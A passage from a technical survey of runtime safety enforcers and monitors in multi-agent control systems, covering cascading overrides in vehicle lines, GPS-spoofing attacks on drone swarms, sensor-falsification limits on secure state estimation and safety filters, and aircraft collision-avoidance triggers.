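Agents can pass on harm without breaking any promise. Suppose a line of cars travels at 10 metres per second, and the gap ahead of each car can shrink by 10 metres before that car's enforcer has to act. An attacker steps in front of the leading car for one second. As in the earlier example with a 3-second wait, the leading car loses 6.5 seconds and ends up 65 metres behind where it would have been. The next car can absorb 10 of those metres, so it falls 55 metres behind. The car after that falls 45 metres behind, and so on.

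Let $D_k$ be the distance that car $k$ loses and $s$ the slack. Let $e$ be any extra distance that a car loses because its enforcer brakes harder than necessary or keeps control for too long. Then

$$D_{k+1} = D_k - s + e \quad \text{as long as } D_k > s,$$

and the chain ends at the first car whose loss the next car can absorb.

If the enforcers waste no distance, six cars behind the leader have to slow down. Their delays add up to 24.5 seconds, so the harm-to-cost ratio rises from 6.5 to 24.5. If each enforcer keeps control for half a second too long, $e$ is 5 metres and the chain reaches eleven cars. If it keeps control for a full second too long, $e$ equals $s$ and the chain reaches every car, however long the line is. A second attack soon after the first also travels further, because the cars have used up their slack. With no wasted distance, it reaches twelve cars instead of six.

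A drone that swerves can enter the trigger regions of several neighbours at once, because a swarm doesn't fly in a line. In a line of vehicles, a disturbance passes from one vehicle to the next, and control engineers call the line "string stable" if the disturbance shrinks as it travels.

### Misleading one drone to crash another

*SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) showed in simulation that an attacker can make one drone in a swarm crash by falsifying the GPS position of another by 5 or 10 metres. Unlike the attacker in Jung and colleagues' study, this attacker doesn't need to fly a drone of its own near the swarm.

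The swarm follows the Vicsek algorithm, which computes each drone's velocity as a sum of several terms. One term points towards the destination, another away from obstacles and nearby drones, and a third towards drones that have strayed too far, to keep the formation together. In one example with five drones, drone 5 is steering around an obstacle when the attacker shifts drone 4's GPS reading. Drone 4 drifts sideways, and the formation term pulls drone 5 after it. This pull is stronger than the avoidance term, so drone 5 hits the obstacle even though its own GPS reading is correct throughout.

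Yao and colleagues' program searches for combinations of drones and timing that cause such a crash. In tests on 100 missions for each of six combinations of swarm size and spoofing distance, it found a working attack in 48.8% of missions on average. With five drones and a spoofing distance of 10 metres, it succeeded in 49% of missions, compared with 8% for a program that chose drones and timing at random. A mission counted as a success if the search found at least one working attack in a simulator, so an attacker with only one attempt would succeed less often.

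*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) introduced a better search method and tested a second algorithm, Olfati-Saber. The table gives the percentage of missions in which the new method found an attack.

| Algorithm and spoofing distance | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 metres | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek, 10 metres | 49 | 65 | 94 |
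| Olfati-Saber, 5 metres | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 metres | 75 | 99 | 100 |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable in both studies. Yao and colleagues attribute this to density, because drones that fly close together have less room to avoid collisions. In their experiments, the drones started within the same 50-metre range regardless of their number, so larger swarms were always denser. The search could also choose from more pairings of a misled drone with a victim, with 20 possible in a swarm of five and 210 in a swarm of fifteen. The results therefore don't show that a large swarm with wide spacing would be equally vulnerable.

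Olfati-Saber gives collision avoidance priority over formation, yet an average of 1.15 seconds of false readings was enough to make it fail, compared with about 8 seconds for Vicsek. In one failure, the misled drone moves away and pulls a second drone towards an obstacle. The second drone reasonably stops to avoid the obstacle, but its neighbours hem it in, and a third drone runs into it.

Neither algorithm had a separate enforcer. A safety filter on drone 5 that put avoiding the obstacle ahead of every other goal could have prevented the Vicsek crash, because drone 5 had accurate readings and the obstacle's position was known. It would have helped less in the Olfati-Saber case. A filter can't free a drone that has nowhere to go, so the third drone's own filter would have had to stop or turn it as well, which passes the problem on to the next drone. All the evidence comes from simulations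 without wind, in which Yao and colleagues changed the GPS readings in software instead of transmitting false signals.

*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) presents Raven, a tool that searches for false data that disrupts a group of robots with as few injections and as little displacement as possible. Raven can also restrict its search to values that stay within normal sensor noise and form a consistent path over time. The tests included simulations and small Crazyflie drones, and covered two collision-avoidance algorithms. In ORCA, two robots on a collision course each carry out half of the avoiding manoeuvre. In GLAS, a neural network imitates a central planner, and a safety module corrects the network's commands.

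A single false data injection could push robots off course or even make them collide. Yeke and colleagues identified five design flaws in ORCA and GLAS and proposed countermeasures. These results are closer to runtime enforcement than those of the swarm studies, because ORCA's purpose is to avoid collisions and GLAS has a dedicated safety module. ORCA also splits the work of avoiding a collision equally between two robots, which resembles the split in distributed Simplex. If false data leads one robot to do less than its half, the other robot's half may not be enough to prevent a collision.

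### Compromised agents in a trained team

The damage also depends on how many agents the attacker can compromise. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied teams that had learned to earn reward while keeping their expected total "safety cost", a penalty for unsafe behaviour, below a limit. The attacker alters the observations of $m$ randomly chosen agents, changing each value by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. It tries to raise the safety cost without reducing the reward, so that an operator who monitors only the reward notices nothing.

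Teammates can partly make up for a compromised agent's dangerous action by adjusting their own. The MinMax attack therefore chooses the actions for compromised agents that would do the most harm after the strongest response it expects from their teammates. It then searches for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that make them choose those actions.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated robot locomotion, driving and a task with robot hands, using four training algorithms. The table shows the safety cost on the six-agent hand task for the version of the attack that directly targets that cost.

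| Training algorithm | No attack | 1 agent compromised | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

In each of these attacks, the average reward was slightly higher than without an attack. The costs vary a lot, however. The largest is 129.8 ± 41.5.

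Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the safety cost that an attack in a single step can add:

$$\tilde{V}_c(s) - V_c(s) \le 2m^2 \epsilon\, L_{\max}\, c_{\text{ind}} \left( p_{\text{unsafe}}(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right)$$

The left side is the expected cost from state $s$ under attack minus the expected cost without one. $L_{\max}$ measures how sharply the agents' policies react to changes in their observations, $c_{\text{ind}}$ is the most that a single agent can influence the cost, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the highest possible chance that the next state is unsafe. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future costs count. At a typical value of 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99. The limit doubles when $\epsilon$ doubles and quadruples when the number of compromised agents doubles. For an attack that lasts a whole episode, the limit also includes a term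 that grows with $m^3$.

The measured costs rose much more slowly than the upper limit. With MACPO, compromising one, two and three agents added 40.4, 60.3 and 63.7 to the cost. If the added cost had grown with the square of $m$, it would have been 161.6 for two agents and 363.6 for three. With WCMASAC, the added cost grew roughly in proportion to $m$. A stronger attack could come closer to the limit, but these experiments don't show that three compromised agents do nine times the harm of one.

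The study tested attacks on policies trained under constraints, with no runtime enforcer. Such training limits the expected total cost but doesn't block individual actions. An enforcer with accurate readings could have vetoed the harmful actions regardless of what the attacker showed the agents, so the figures are weak evidence of how a team with an enforcer would perform. The attacker also had full access to the policies and needed about 0.6 seconds of computation per step, which is too slow for many control loops.

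Two of the findings do carry over to enforcers. First, a team can perform its task well while becoming less safe, so operators should monitor overrides and near misses separately from performance. Second, an attacker can plan around the defensive reactions of an agent's teammates. Overrides are also defensive reactions, and they may be easier to predict than those of a trained policy because they follow a fixed rule.

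### Assuming the worst about neighbours

An agent that doesn't rely on its neighbours' promises can't suffer when they break them. Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, developed a safety filter on this principle for groups with adversarial members. They describe the safe set with a function $h$ that is negative in safe states and zero at the edge. (This reverses the sign of the barrier functions described earlier.) Every agent's command can raise or lower $h$. The normal agents must choose commands that satisfy

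$$\sum_{i \in \text{normal}} c_i(u_i) + \sum_{j \in \text{adversaries}} c_j^{\max} + \alpha(h) + \eta \le 0.$$

Here $c_i(u_i)$ is the rate at which agent $i$'s command $u_i$ raises $h$, and $c_j^{\max}$ is the fastest rate at which adversary $j$ can physically raise it. The term $\alpha(h)$ is negative inside the safe set, so it allows $h$ to rise quickly when the group is far from the edge and more slowly as the group gets closer. The margin $\eta$ covers disturbances and changes between sensor readings.

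For example, suppose two robots on a track must stay at least 10 metres apart, and each can travel at up to 8 metres per second in either direction. When they are $d$ metres apart, the filter lets the gap close at up to $0.5(d - 10) - 1$ metres per second, where the 1 is subtracted for the margin. The table shows a robot's maximum approach speed if the two share this allowance equally and if the other robot might be hostile. A negative speed means the robot has to back away.

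| Distance (metres) | Allowed speed, cooperative neighbour (m/s) | Allowed speed, possibly hostile neighbour (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | 6 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | −4 |
| 12 | 0 | −8 |

The robot has to retreat from a neighbour 20 metres away, even if that neighbour is standing still and turns out to be friendly. At 12 metres it needs its full reverse speed, which is just enough. If the other robot could reach 10 metres per second, or if a second hostile robot closed in from behind, no permitted command would keep the gap safe.

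The same holds for larger groups. Near the edge of the safe set, the most the normal agents can do together to keep the system safe has to outweigh the most the adversaries can do together to make it unsafe, plus the margin. If it does, the guarantee holds against anything the adversaries can physically do. Usevitch and Panagou demonstrated the method in simulations, but they note that nobody knows in general when suitable commands exist.

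They also assume that the normal agents know which agents are adversaries. This is a serious limitation because, in the version without a central computer, each normal agent broadcasts its commands and plans around the latest ones it has received. An adversary that the group takes for a normal agent could broadcast one command and carry out another. Without a way to identify adversaries, the safe choice is to treat every neighbour as hostile and accept the lower speeds everywhere.

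Later work applies the approach to more situations. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a survey, includes an application to adversaries that chase other agents. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the guarantees to rules that are hard to express as a single number, such as "at least three of these five conditions must hold". That paper is purely theoretical. Its margin is proportional to the time between sensor readings, so reading the sensors twice as often halves the margin. The margin also grows with the combined strength of all the agents' commands, so large groups may need wide margins.

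Designers can't use worst-case assumptions for a column of cars. They have to rely on promises about how the cars will behave, and even these restrict what the cars can do. In Brorholt and colleagues' ten-car experiment, the best shielded policy kept an average gap of about 29 metres. The best policy from an unshielded learning method kept about 19 metres, but only by risking a crash.

### Keeping a chain of overrides short

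A larger safety margin can make chains of overrides longer. In the line of cars above, if each enforcer acts 5 metres earlier but the cars stay the same distance apart, the slack falls from 10 metres to 5, and the same attack slows twelve cars instead of six. The designers would have to increase the spacing as well to avoid lengthening the chain, which leaves room for fewer cars.

A more efficient way to limit the chain is to divide the line into groups with long gaps between them. If each car normally takes up 25 metres, including its gap, ten cars need 250 metres of road. Adding 55 metres after every tenth car gives that gap 65 metres of slack, enough to absorb the whole loss from one attack, and reduces the number of cars on the road by about 18%. Designers can also return control sooner after each override. In the example, the delay must stay below one second for the chain to die out,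 which limits how much latching designers can use.

The equivalent in a swarm is to limit how strongly one drone can pull on another. This loosens the formation, and when Jung and colleagues capped similar forces, the swarm often got stuck. Yao and colleagues recommend allowing for sensor errors when tuning a swarm, checking GPS against other sensors, and giving more protection to missions that pass close to obstacles. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the safety cost predicted by a team's model with the actual cost, which could reveal an attack that leaves performance intact.

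Even if operators notice that something is wrong, they may blame the wrong agent. In the drone attacks, the drone that crashes is not the one with the false position, so an operator who grounds it leaves the misled drone in the swarm. Protocols that help a group agree despite dishonest members don't solve this either, as Yao and colleagues point out. They detect a member that gives different neighbours different information, but here every drone receives the same false position and they all agree on it.

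## False sensor readings and what a monitor can still guarantee

A monitor can detect a false reading only by checking it against other measurements. The number it needs depends on how many readings an attacker can falsify and how much the monitor has to determine.

### Two sensors that disagree

Suppose a monitor must brake when the distance to an obstacle falls below 5 metres. One of its two distance sensors reads 2 metres and the other reads 12, and an attacker may have falsified one of them. The vehicle hits the obstacle if the monitor relies on the 12 and the 2 is correct, or stops unnecessarily if it relies on the 2 and the 12 is correct. Better software can't resolve this, because the readings are the same whichever one is false. Averaging doesn't help either. The average is 7 metres, so the monitor would not brake, and an attacker can always push the average above 5 by making the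 false reading large enough.

A third sensor lets the monitor identify the false reading, provided that the attacker can still falsify only one. If the third sensor also reads 2, the 12 must be false, since otherwise two sensors would be false. The monitor doesn't need to know in advance which sensors are accurate, but the limit of one must be right. If the attacker controls two of the three sensors and sets both to 12, the monitor rejects the accurate reading and the vehicle drives on.

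If all the sensors measure the same quantity and $q$ of them may be false, a monitor needs at least $2q + 1$ sensors, because $2q$ could split evenly between true and false readings. For example, if an attacker can falsify two sensors, the monitor needs five.

### Why the rule is 2q

Most machines have sensors that measure different things, so a majority vote among sensors isn't enough. A vehicle on a straight track might have two position sensors and two speed sensors. The monitor can calculate speed from successive position readings, but it can't calculate position from speed readings without knowing where the vehicle started. If an attacker adds 10 metres to the output of one position sensor, the monitor gets two different positions that both fit the speed readings. It can detect that something is wrong but can't tell which position sensor is at fault.

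Control engineers call a system observable if a monitor can compute its state from a history of measurements. The system is $k$-sparse observable if the monitor can still do this without any $k$ of its channels (streams of measurements). The vehicle is 1-sparse observable, because removing any one sensor leaves at least one position sensor. It isn't 2-sparse observable, because removing both position sensors leaves only the speed. A third position sensor would make it 2-sparse observable.

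Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved a result equivalent to the following in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. A monitor can always recover the state of a linear system despite $q$ corrupted channels if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable, meaning that the state can still be determined after any $2q$ channels are removed. The proof compares two explanations of the same readings. Suppose state $a$ fits the readings if one group of $q$ channels is false, and state $b$ fits them if a different group of $q$ channels is false. The channels outside both groups are accurate under either explanation. If those channels alone determine the state, $a$ and $b$ must be the same. Otherwise, an attacker can falsify $q$ channels so that the readings fit two different states equally well. The monitor must be able to do without $2q$ channels,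 although the attacker controls only $q$, because either group could be the false one.

An attacker who controls half the channels therefore always wins. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that almost every linear system (in the mathematical sense of "almost every") can tolerate any number of false channels below half. Engineered machines are often exceptions. The vehicle has four channels, and a typical system of that size would tolerate one false channel, but the vehicle tolerates none because its speed sensors can't replace its position sensors.

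The attacker in this model may send any values but has to keep attacking the same channels. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. They also note that recovering the state can take a great deal of computation, because the best method looks for the smallest set of false channels that explains the data, and nobody knows a fast general way to find it. They offer a faster approximation, which may correct fewer false channels.

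### From estimating the state to enforcing a rule

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies this rule to Simplex-style enforcers in mobile networks. A learned controller moves load between radio cells, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback when the load gets too far from its target. Many of the monitor's readings come from phones, which an attacker can easily acquire. The main example is a ring of six cells, with one channel of phone readings per cell and two base-station counters that phones can't forge. The state is each cell's deviation from its target load, scaled so that 1 means overload.

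The attacker controls $q$ sensor channels and can also influence the learned controller. The theorem assumes noiseless measurements, an immediate handover, and a monitor that hands over only once the state has left the trigger set. Under these assumptions, the monitor keeps the system safe against every attack on $q$ channels if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable.

One direction of the proof assumes that the system is $2q$-sparse observable. The monitor can then compute the true state, by the result of Fawzi and colleagues. Because the trigger set lies inside the recoverable set, the monitor hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

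The other direction constructs an attack. If the system isn't $2q$-sparse observable, some pattern of change in the state appears on at most $2q$ channels. For example, number the cells 0 to 5 and put the trusted counters at cells 0 and 3, on opposite sides of the ring. Let the load rise in cells 1 and 2 and fall by the same amount in cells 4 and 5. Cells 0 and 3 each have one neighbour with extra load and one with too little, so the effects cancel and the trusted counters show no change. Only four channels show the pattern. An attacker who controls the channels of cells 1 and 2 can make those cells look normal, and two explanations then fit the readings:

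- Cells 1 and 2 are overloaded, and their readings are false.
- Cells 1 and 2 are normal, and the readings of cells 4 and 5 are false.

Each explanation needs two false channels, so a monitor that allows for two can't rule out either. If the cells are normal, the state is still in the trigger set, and the monitor isn't allowed to intervene. It therefore can't intervene when cells 1 and 2 are overloaded either. This is the same problem as choosing between 2 metres and 12 metres, with two channels on each side instead of one.

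A better detector would not help, because a detector relies on some difference between normal and forged readings, and this attack leaves none. Al-Eryani cites a machine-learning detector that caught between 62% and 99% of forged network measurements, depending on how far the attacker had inflated them.

The attacker must be able to push the state into the hidden pattern and needs an accurate model of the network. The controller could produce the pattern when it could adjust at least three of the six cells, but not with only one or two. When the model was off by 1%, the attack disturbed other channels enough for the monitor to detect it in 92% of random trials, compared with 76% when the model was off by 0.5%. Designers can't count on attackers having inaccurate models, but such errors make the attack harder in practice than in the proof.

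### When only part of the state matters

A monitor needs only enough of the state to determine whether the system is about to break the rule. The safety-relevant quantity is $Hx$, where $x$ is the state and $H$ is a matrix that selects or combines the parts the rule depends on. If several states fit the readings but all give the same $Hx$, the ambiguity is harmless. Al-Eryani's second theorem therefore replaces $2q$-sparse observability with the weaker condition that, after any $2q$ channels are removed, the remaining channels must still determine $Hx$.

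The table shows how many false channels the six-cell ring tolerates under different rules.

| What the rule limits | False channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| The load of every cell | 1 |
| The load of one cell | 2 |
| The loads of two opposite cells | 2 |
| The loads of three neighbouring cells | 1 |
| The loads of three alternating cells | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

The improvement for the total load comes with a weaker condition, which no longer forbids overloading individual cells. In the pattern above, the attacker can still overload cells 1 and 2, but the total doesn't change because the deficit in cells 4 and 5 cancels the extra load. The weaker condition is useful only if the operator cares only about the total.

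The gain also depends on the network. In 32 simulated networks, limiting only the total load increased the number of tolerable false channels in 78% of cases, and limiting only one cell did so in 56%. Networks arranged as a one-way chain showed no gain.

Before Al-Eryani's preprint, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) used an equivalent condition in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* to prove that a safety filter can protect a system with false sensors. Al-Eryani does not cite them. His contribution is to show that the condition is also necessary for a monitor that switches to a fallback. The example in the earlier paper is a vehicle on a flat surface with two sensors for each coordinate of its position and velocity. With one false sensor, the proof covers a limit on the vehicle's velocity whichever sensor the attacker chooses, but it doesn't cover a limit on its position,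 for the same reason as on the straight track.

### Acting on every state that fits

When the readings don't determine the state, a monitor can still work out the set of all states that fit them. A set-valued monitor hands over control as soon as any of these possible states lies outside the trigger set. With readings of 2 and 12 metres, it brakes, because the true distance could be 2 metres. It can't miss a danger as long as the true state is among the possible states. With noiseless measurements, the true state is among them unless the attacker controls more channels than the monitor allows for.

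Al-Eryani ran one simulated attack against five monitors. The system is safe as long as no cell's deviation exceeds 1.

| Monitor | Largest deviation | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on one possible state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits one state to all readings by least squares | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Hands over whenever the possible states conflict | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Set-valued | 0.580 | Step 13 |
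| Set-valued, but using out-of-date states | 18.5 | Step 18 |

In the first row, the system left the safe set at step 16, when the monitor's estimate of the deviation was too low by a factor of 65. The set-valued monitor prevented this exit and let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that hands over control at any conflict.

The calculation uses a window of past readings to find the possible states at the start of that window. The monitor then has to project each state forward to the present. The version in the last row skipped this projection and handed over two steps after the system had become unsafe.

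The least-squares monitor also kept the system safe, which may seem surprising given the earlier average of 7 metres. But this result comes from a single attack, which Al-Eryani designed to exploit the ambiguity between possible states. An attacker who knew that the monitor blended its readings could choose larger false values to pull the estimate down.

### How much noise the monitor can tolerate

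Real sensors are noisy, which enlarges the set of states that fit the readings. As a result, the monitor hands over more often, sometimes when nothing is wrong. Al-Eryani derived a condition for avoiding these needless handovers.

Let $\tau$ be the level that triggers a handover, and $\tau_0$ the level up to which the designers want the learned controller to run uninterrupted. Let $v$ be the largest total noise in one window of readings. The margin $\gamma$ is defined so that if the safety-relevant quantity changes by $d$, the readings left after removing the $2q$ channels whose loss does the most damage change by at least $\gamma d$.

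Any state in the set must match the accurate readings to within $v$. Two such states can therefore differ by at most $2v$ in the readings that both treat as accurate, so $\gamma d \le 2v$, and they can differ by at most $2v/\gamma$ in the safety-relevant quantity. If the true value is no higher than $\tau_0$, no state in the set has a value above $\tau_0 + 2v/\gamma$. The monitor stays quiet if this is no higher than $\tau$, which gives the condition

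$$\gamma \ge \frac{2v}{\tau - \tau_0}.$$

In the preprint's example, $\gamma$ is 0.913, $\tau$ is 0.3 and $\tau_0$ is 0.2, so the gap between the two levels is 0.1.

- For $v = 0.01$, the right side is $2 \times 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.2$. The margin is larger, so the controller can run.
- For $v = 0.1$, the right side is $2 \times 0.1 / 0.1 = 2$. The margin is smaller, so the attacker can cause needless handovers.

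The monitor can tolerate noise up to about 0.046. To tolerate noise of 0.1 without raising the trigger level, the designers would need a gap of $2 \times 0.1 / 0.913 = 0.219$. They could then guarantee uninterrupted operation only for deviations up to about 0.08, instead of the 0.2 they wanted.

The condition concerns only availability, the share of time the learned controller runs. Under bounded noise, the set-valued monitor never misses a danger, even if the margin is zero. But with a margin of zero the set is unbounded, and the system stays in its fallback permanently. Designers who can't meet the condition must either accept needless overrides to preserve safety or let the controller run while some possible states are dangerous, which an attacker can exploit. If the noise has no firm upper limit, the monitor may wrongly exclude the true state, so safety fails with some probability that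 the designers have to calculate.

Designers should also compute the margin itself, not only check whether it is zero, and compare it with the right side of the condition, which gives the smallest margin worth counting. Al-Eryani fitted a model of the ring to simulated data, with an error of about 0.14%. The error made hidden patterns look very slightly visible, so the ring appeared to tolerate 3 false channels instead of 1. A designer who checked only whether the margin was zero would have greatly overestimated the protection. The margin for the true budget hardly changed, from 0.0757 to 0.0766.

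### Where to place trusted sensors

A trusted sensor is one that the attacker can't falsify. The table shows how many false channels the six-cell ring tolerates with different numbers of trusted counters.

| Trusted counters | If any channel may be false | If only phone-derived channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the budget rises from 2 to 6 if the designers can assume that the attacker reaches only the six phone-derived channels. The three counters determine the whole state on their own, so the monitor can ignore the phone readings even if all of them are false. With two counters on opposite sides of the ring, the same assumption does not raise the budget. Al-Eryani points out that his own main example has this weakness.

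Good placement can replace an extra counter. The ring tolerated two false channels with two adjacent counters, but only one with two counters on opposite sides. Counters at cells 0 and 3 both miss the hidden pattern described earlier, but a counter at cell 1 would detect it. Al-Eryani's placement method selected two adjacent counters on this ring, which are enough to determine the state by themselves. Adjacent counters could be the worse choice on a different network, so designers have to compute the placement for each one. Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard in general, but repeatedly adding the most useful counter produced the best answer in all five configurations he tested.

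Designers can also limit what an attacker can do with an untrusted channel. In the preprint's example, the learned controller could still run even if an attacker could shift every phone-derived reading by up to about 0.13. Checks on how far a reading can plausibly move could enforce such a limit.

Another option leaves the sensors as they are and changes how the machine responds. Fawzi and colleagues considered machines whose inner control loop has reliable readings, while an attacker can falsify the readings sent to a remote monitor. They proved that designers can usually tune the inner loop so that no change in the machine's state shows up on only a few channels. The monitor can then tolerate false readings on fewer than half of its channels. This requires protected wiring for the inner loop, so the approach still depends on some trusted sensors.

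### Who decides when the fallback runs

An adversary who can drive the state to the trigger level can still choose when the fallback runs. In the simulated attack, the set-valued monitor prevented an overload, but the attacker forced a handover at step 13. No monitor that reads the same channels can avoid this, and perfect sensors would not help, because the state really is approaching the limit. The system stalls instead of becoming unsafe, so designers still need the defences against deliberate stops.

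The theorem deserves more confidence than the specific numbers. The preprint has a single author, who works for NeuroBazar, and the tests used simulations, mostly of linear systems with six cells. Nobody has tried the monitor on a real network. The proof of when a monitor is safe relies on established results about secure estimation and the standard argument for Simplex. The attack that proves the converse follows the same logic as Fawzi and colleagues' proof, and the condition on noise takes only a few lines of algebra that anyone can check. The specific numbers have no such support, and Al-Eryani claims only the mechanisms.

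Two of the theorem's assumptions matter especially for enforcers: there is no delay between a reading and the handover, and the attacker keeps to the same channels. Al-Eryani reports that an attacker who switches between channels can defeat systems that withstand a fixed attack. He leaves both delays and channel switching to a companion paper that he has not yet finished.

### Safety filters for false readings

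A safety filter based on a barrier function requires the exact state. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) developed a version that works with noisy or estimated states, even if the designers don't know how large the error is. They demonstrated it in simulations, and designed it for uncertainty about the state in general, not for an attacker who can choose any false value.

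Secure safety filters address that attacker and extend the set-valued approach to continuous commands. The filter finds every state that fits the readings, then picks the command closest to the agent's proposal that would be safe in all of them. In a 2024 simulation, Tan and colleagues falsified three of a vehicle's eight sensors. Four states fitted the readings, and the filter kept the vehicle inside a square boundary whichever of them was true.

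In *Secure Safety Filter*, a later team (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a real quadcopter. The drone had eight sensor channels, two for each horizontal coordinate and two for each horizontal velocity. The filter allowed for one false channel. It ignored each channel in turn and checked whether the other seven agreed with one another and with how the drone moves. The drone flew a square circuit with corners at 2.8 on each axis, inside a boundary at 3. The team falsified one reading of the first coordinate in four ways.

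| False reading | Ordinary safety filter | Secure safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | Drone crossed the boundary | Drone returned and resumed its circuit |
| True value plus random noise | Drone stayed inside | Drone stayed inside |
| A quarter of the true value | Drone crossed the boundary | Drone returned and resumed its circuit |
| True value plus 1.5 | Drone crossed the boundary | Drone stayed inside but kept away from one side |

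The rows differ because the filter can discard a position reading that conflicts with the velocity readings. A reading that stays at 2.5 while the drone moves conflicts with them, and so does one that changes at a quarter of the drone's speed. A reading that is always 1.5 too high changes at the right speed, so the filter has to allow for both the reported position and the true one. To keep both below 3, it has to keep the true position below 1.5 on that side.

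An attacker could go further and stall the drone. The permitted region is 6 units wide, so if the false reading were 7 units too high, the true and false positions could not both lie inside it. Eventually, no command would be safe for both positions. In that case, the team's software orders the drone to hold still. The drone would remain inside the boundary.

The safety guarantee assumes that at most one channel is false, the noise has a known limit, and a simple linear model describes the drone well enough. The filter must also find a safe command at every step, which Tan and colleagues say is hard to verify in advance. Stopping in place is a reasonable fallback for a quadcopter inside a boundary, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't hold still.

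The experiment also tested the filter under easier conditions than a real attack would. The drone carried two separate sensor units, but in the reported flights the second set of readings was a software copy of the first. Two real units would have disagreed slightly even without an attack. The team also changed the readings in software, whereas a false GPS signal sent by radio would probably reach both receivers. Both readings of a coordinate could then be false, which is more than the filter allows for. Designers should therefore count the independent ways an attacker can get in, because counting sensors can make a system seem safer than it is.

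The method also works for systems that no linear model describes well. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, simulated a vehicle with five sensors, any three of which determine its state unless it is standing still or moving exactly along one of the axes. The attacker falsified both position sensors so that the vehicle appeared to follow its planned path. Without the secure filter, the vehicle left the permitted strip while the remote controller received normal-looking readings. The filter, which used all five sensors, kept it inside.

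The proof in that paper gives two levels of protection against $s$ false sensors. If the exact state can be recovered after removing any $2s$ sensors, the filter always finds a safe command. If it can be recovered after removing any $s$ sensors but not any $2s$, the filter keeps the vehicle safe as long as it can find a command that is safe in every possible state. The simulated vehicle had five sensors, two of them false, and its state could be recovered after removing any two but no more, so it had the weaker protection.

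All these filters have to try many combinations of sensors at each step. There are 8 combinations for eight channels with one false, 56 for eight channels with three false, and about 30 million for 30 channels with ten false. The methods therefore suit single machines with a few sensors better than large groups of agents.

### Why authentication does not make a reading true

Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. It stops an outsider from sending messages in another agent's name. Some safety systems lack even this protection, which makes false aircraft alerts possible. But an authenticated sender can still be wrong or dishonest. An intruder who takes over a sensor can use its keys to sign any value.

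An attacker can also make a sensor give false readings without touching its software. The 2025 papers on secure filters cite attacks that used sound to alter the output of motion sensors, and an incident in which false GPS signals were suspected of misleading a military drone. The sensor then signs its false reading correctly. Authentication can still reduce how many channels an attacker can falsify, so it may help a system stay within its budget, but it can't supply the independent measurements a monitor needs to find false readings. For the same reason, a monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises has a budget of zero if an attacker can influence all of those agents.

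In the hardest case, an attacker uses a group of phones to create real traffic in one cell and report it truthfully. This moves the state towards the trigger level even though every signature is valid and every measurement is correct. In Al-Eryani's simulation of this attack, the system stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period, but not with 5. The monitor measured the load correctly and handed over to the fallback when it should, but the fallback could not shed load fast enough. Better sensors would not have changed the result. The operator would have needed a fallback with more capacity, or a limit on how much load a group of phones can create.

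## Unauthenticated triggers in aircraft, trains and traffic signals

Airliners, Polish trains and American traffic signals all have enforcers that act on transmissions from outside. Researchers and saboteurs have found that some of these enforcers accept the right transmission from anyone, because the protocol doesn't authenticate the sender. An attacker can therefore trigger an override from a distance, without tampering with the victim's equipment.

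### How airliners avoid each other

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last defence against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It relies on transponders, which are radios that answer questions from radar stations and other aircraft. TCAS listens for transponders nearby and interrogates each one repeatedly. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the direction of the signal gives a rough bearing. TCAS works out the distance from the timing. As Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, explain, a modern transponder waits exactly 128 microseconds before it replies. TCAS subtracts this delay from the total time $\Delta T$ and multiplies the rest by half the speed of light $c$:

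$$R = \frac{c}{2}\left(\Delta T - 128\ \mu s\right)$$

TCAS then estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory at 40 seconds, which warns the pilots to look out. At 25 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or level off. Aircraft closing at 240 metres per second are then about 6 kilometres apart. TCAS issues these advisories only if the aircraft's altitudes are also close or converging. The resolution advisory is the override. On most aircraft the pilot has to carry it out, but some Airbus aircraft fly the manoeuvre themselves.

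Two aircraft have to coordinate because they could still collide if both climbed. Each TCAS sends the other the direction to avoid, and a fixed rule settles any disagreement. An aircraft with an older transponder can report its altitude but can't coordinate, so the other aircraft's TCAS chooses a direction on its own.

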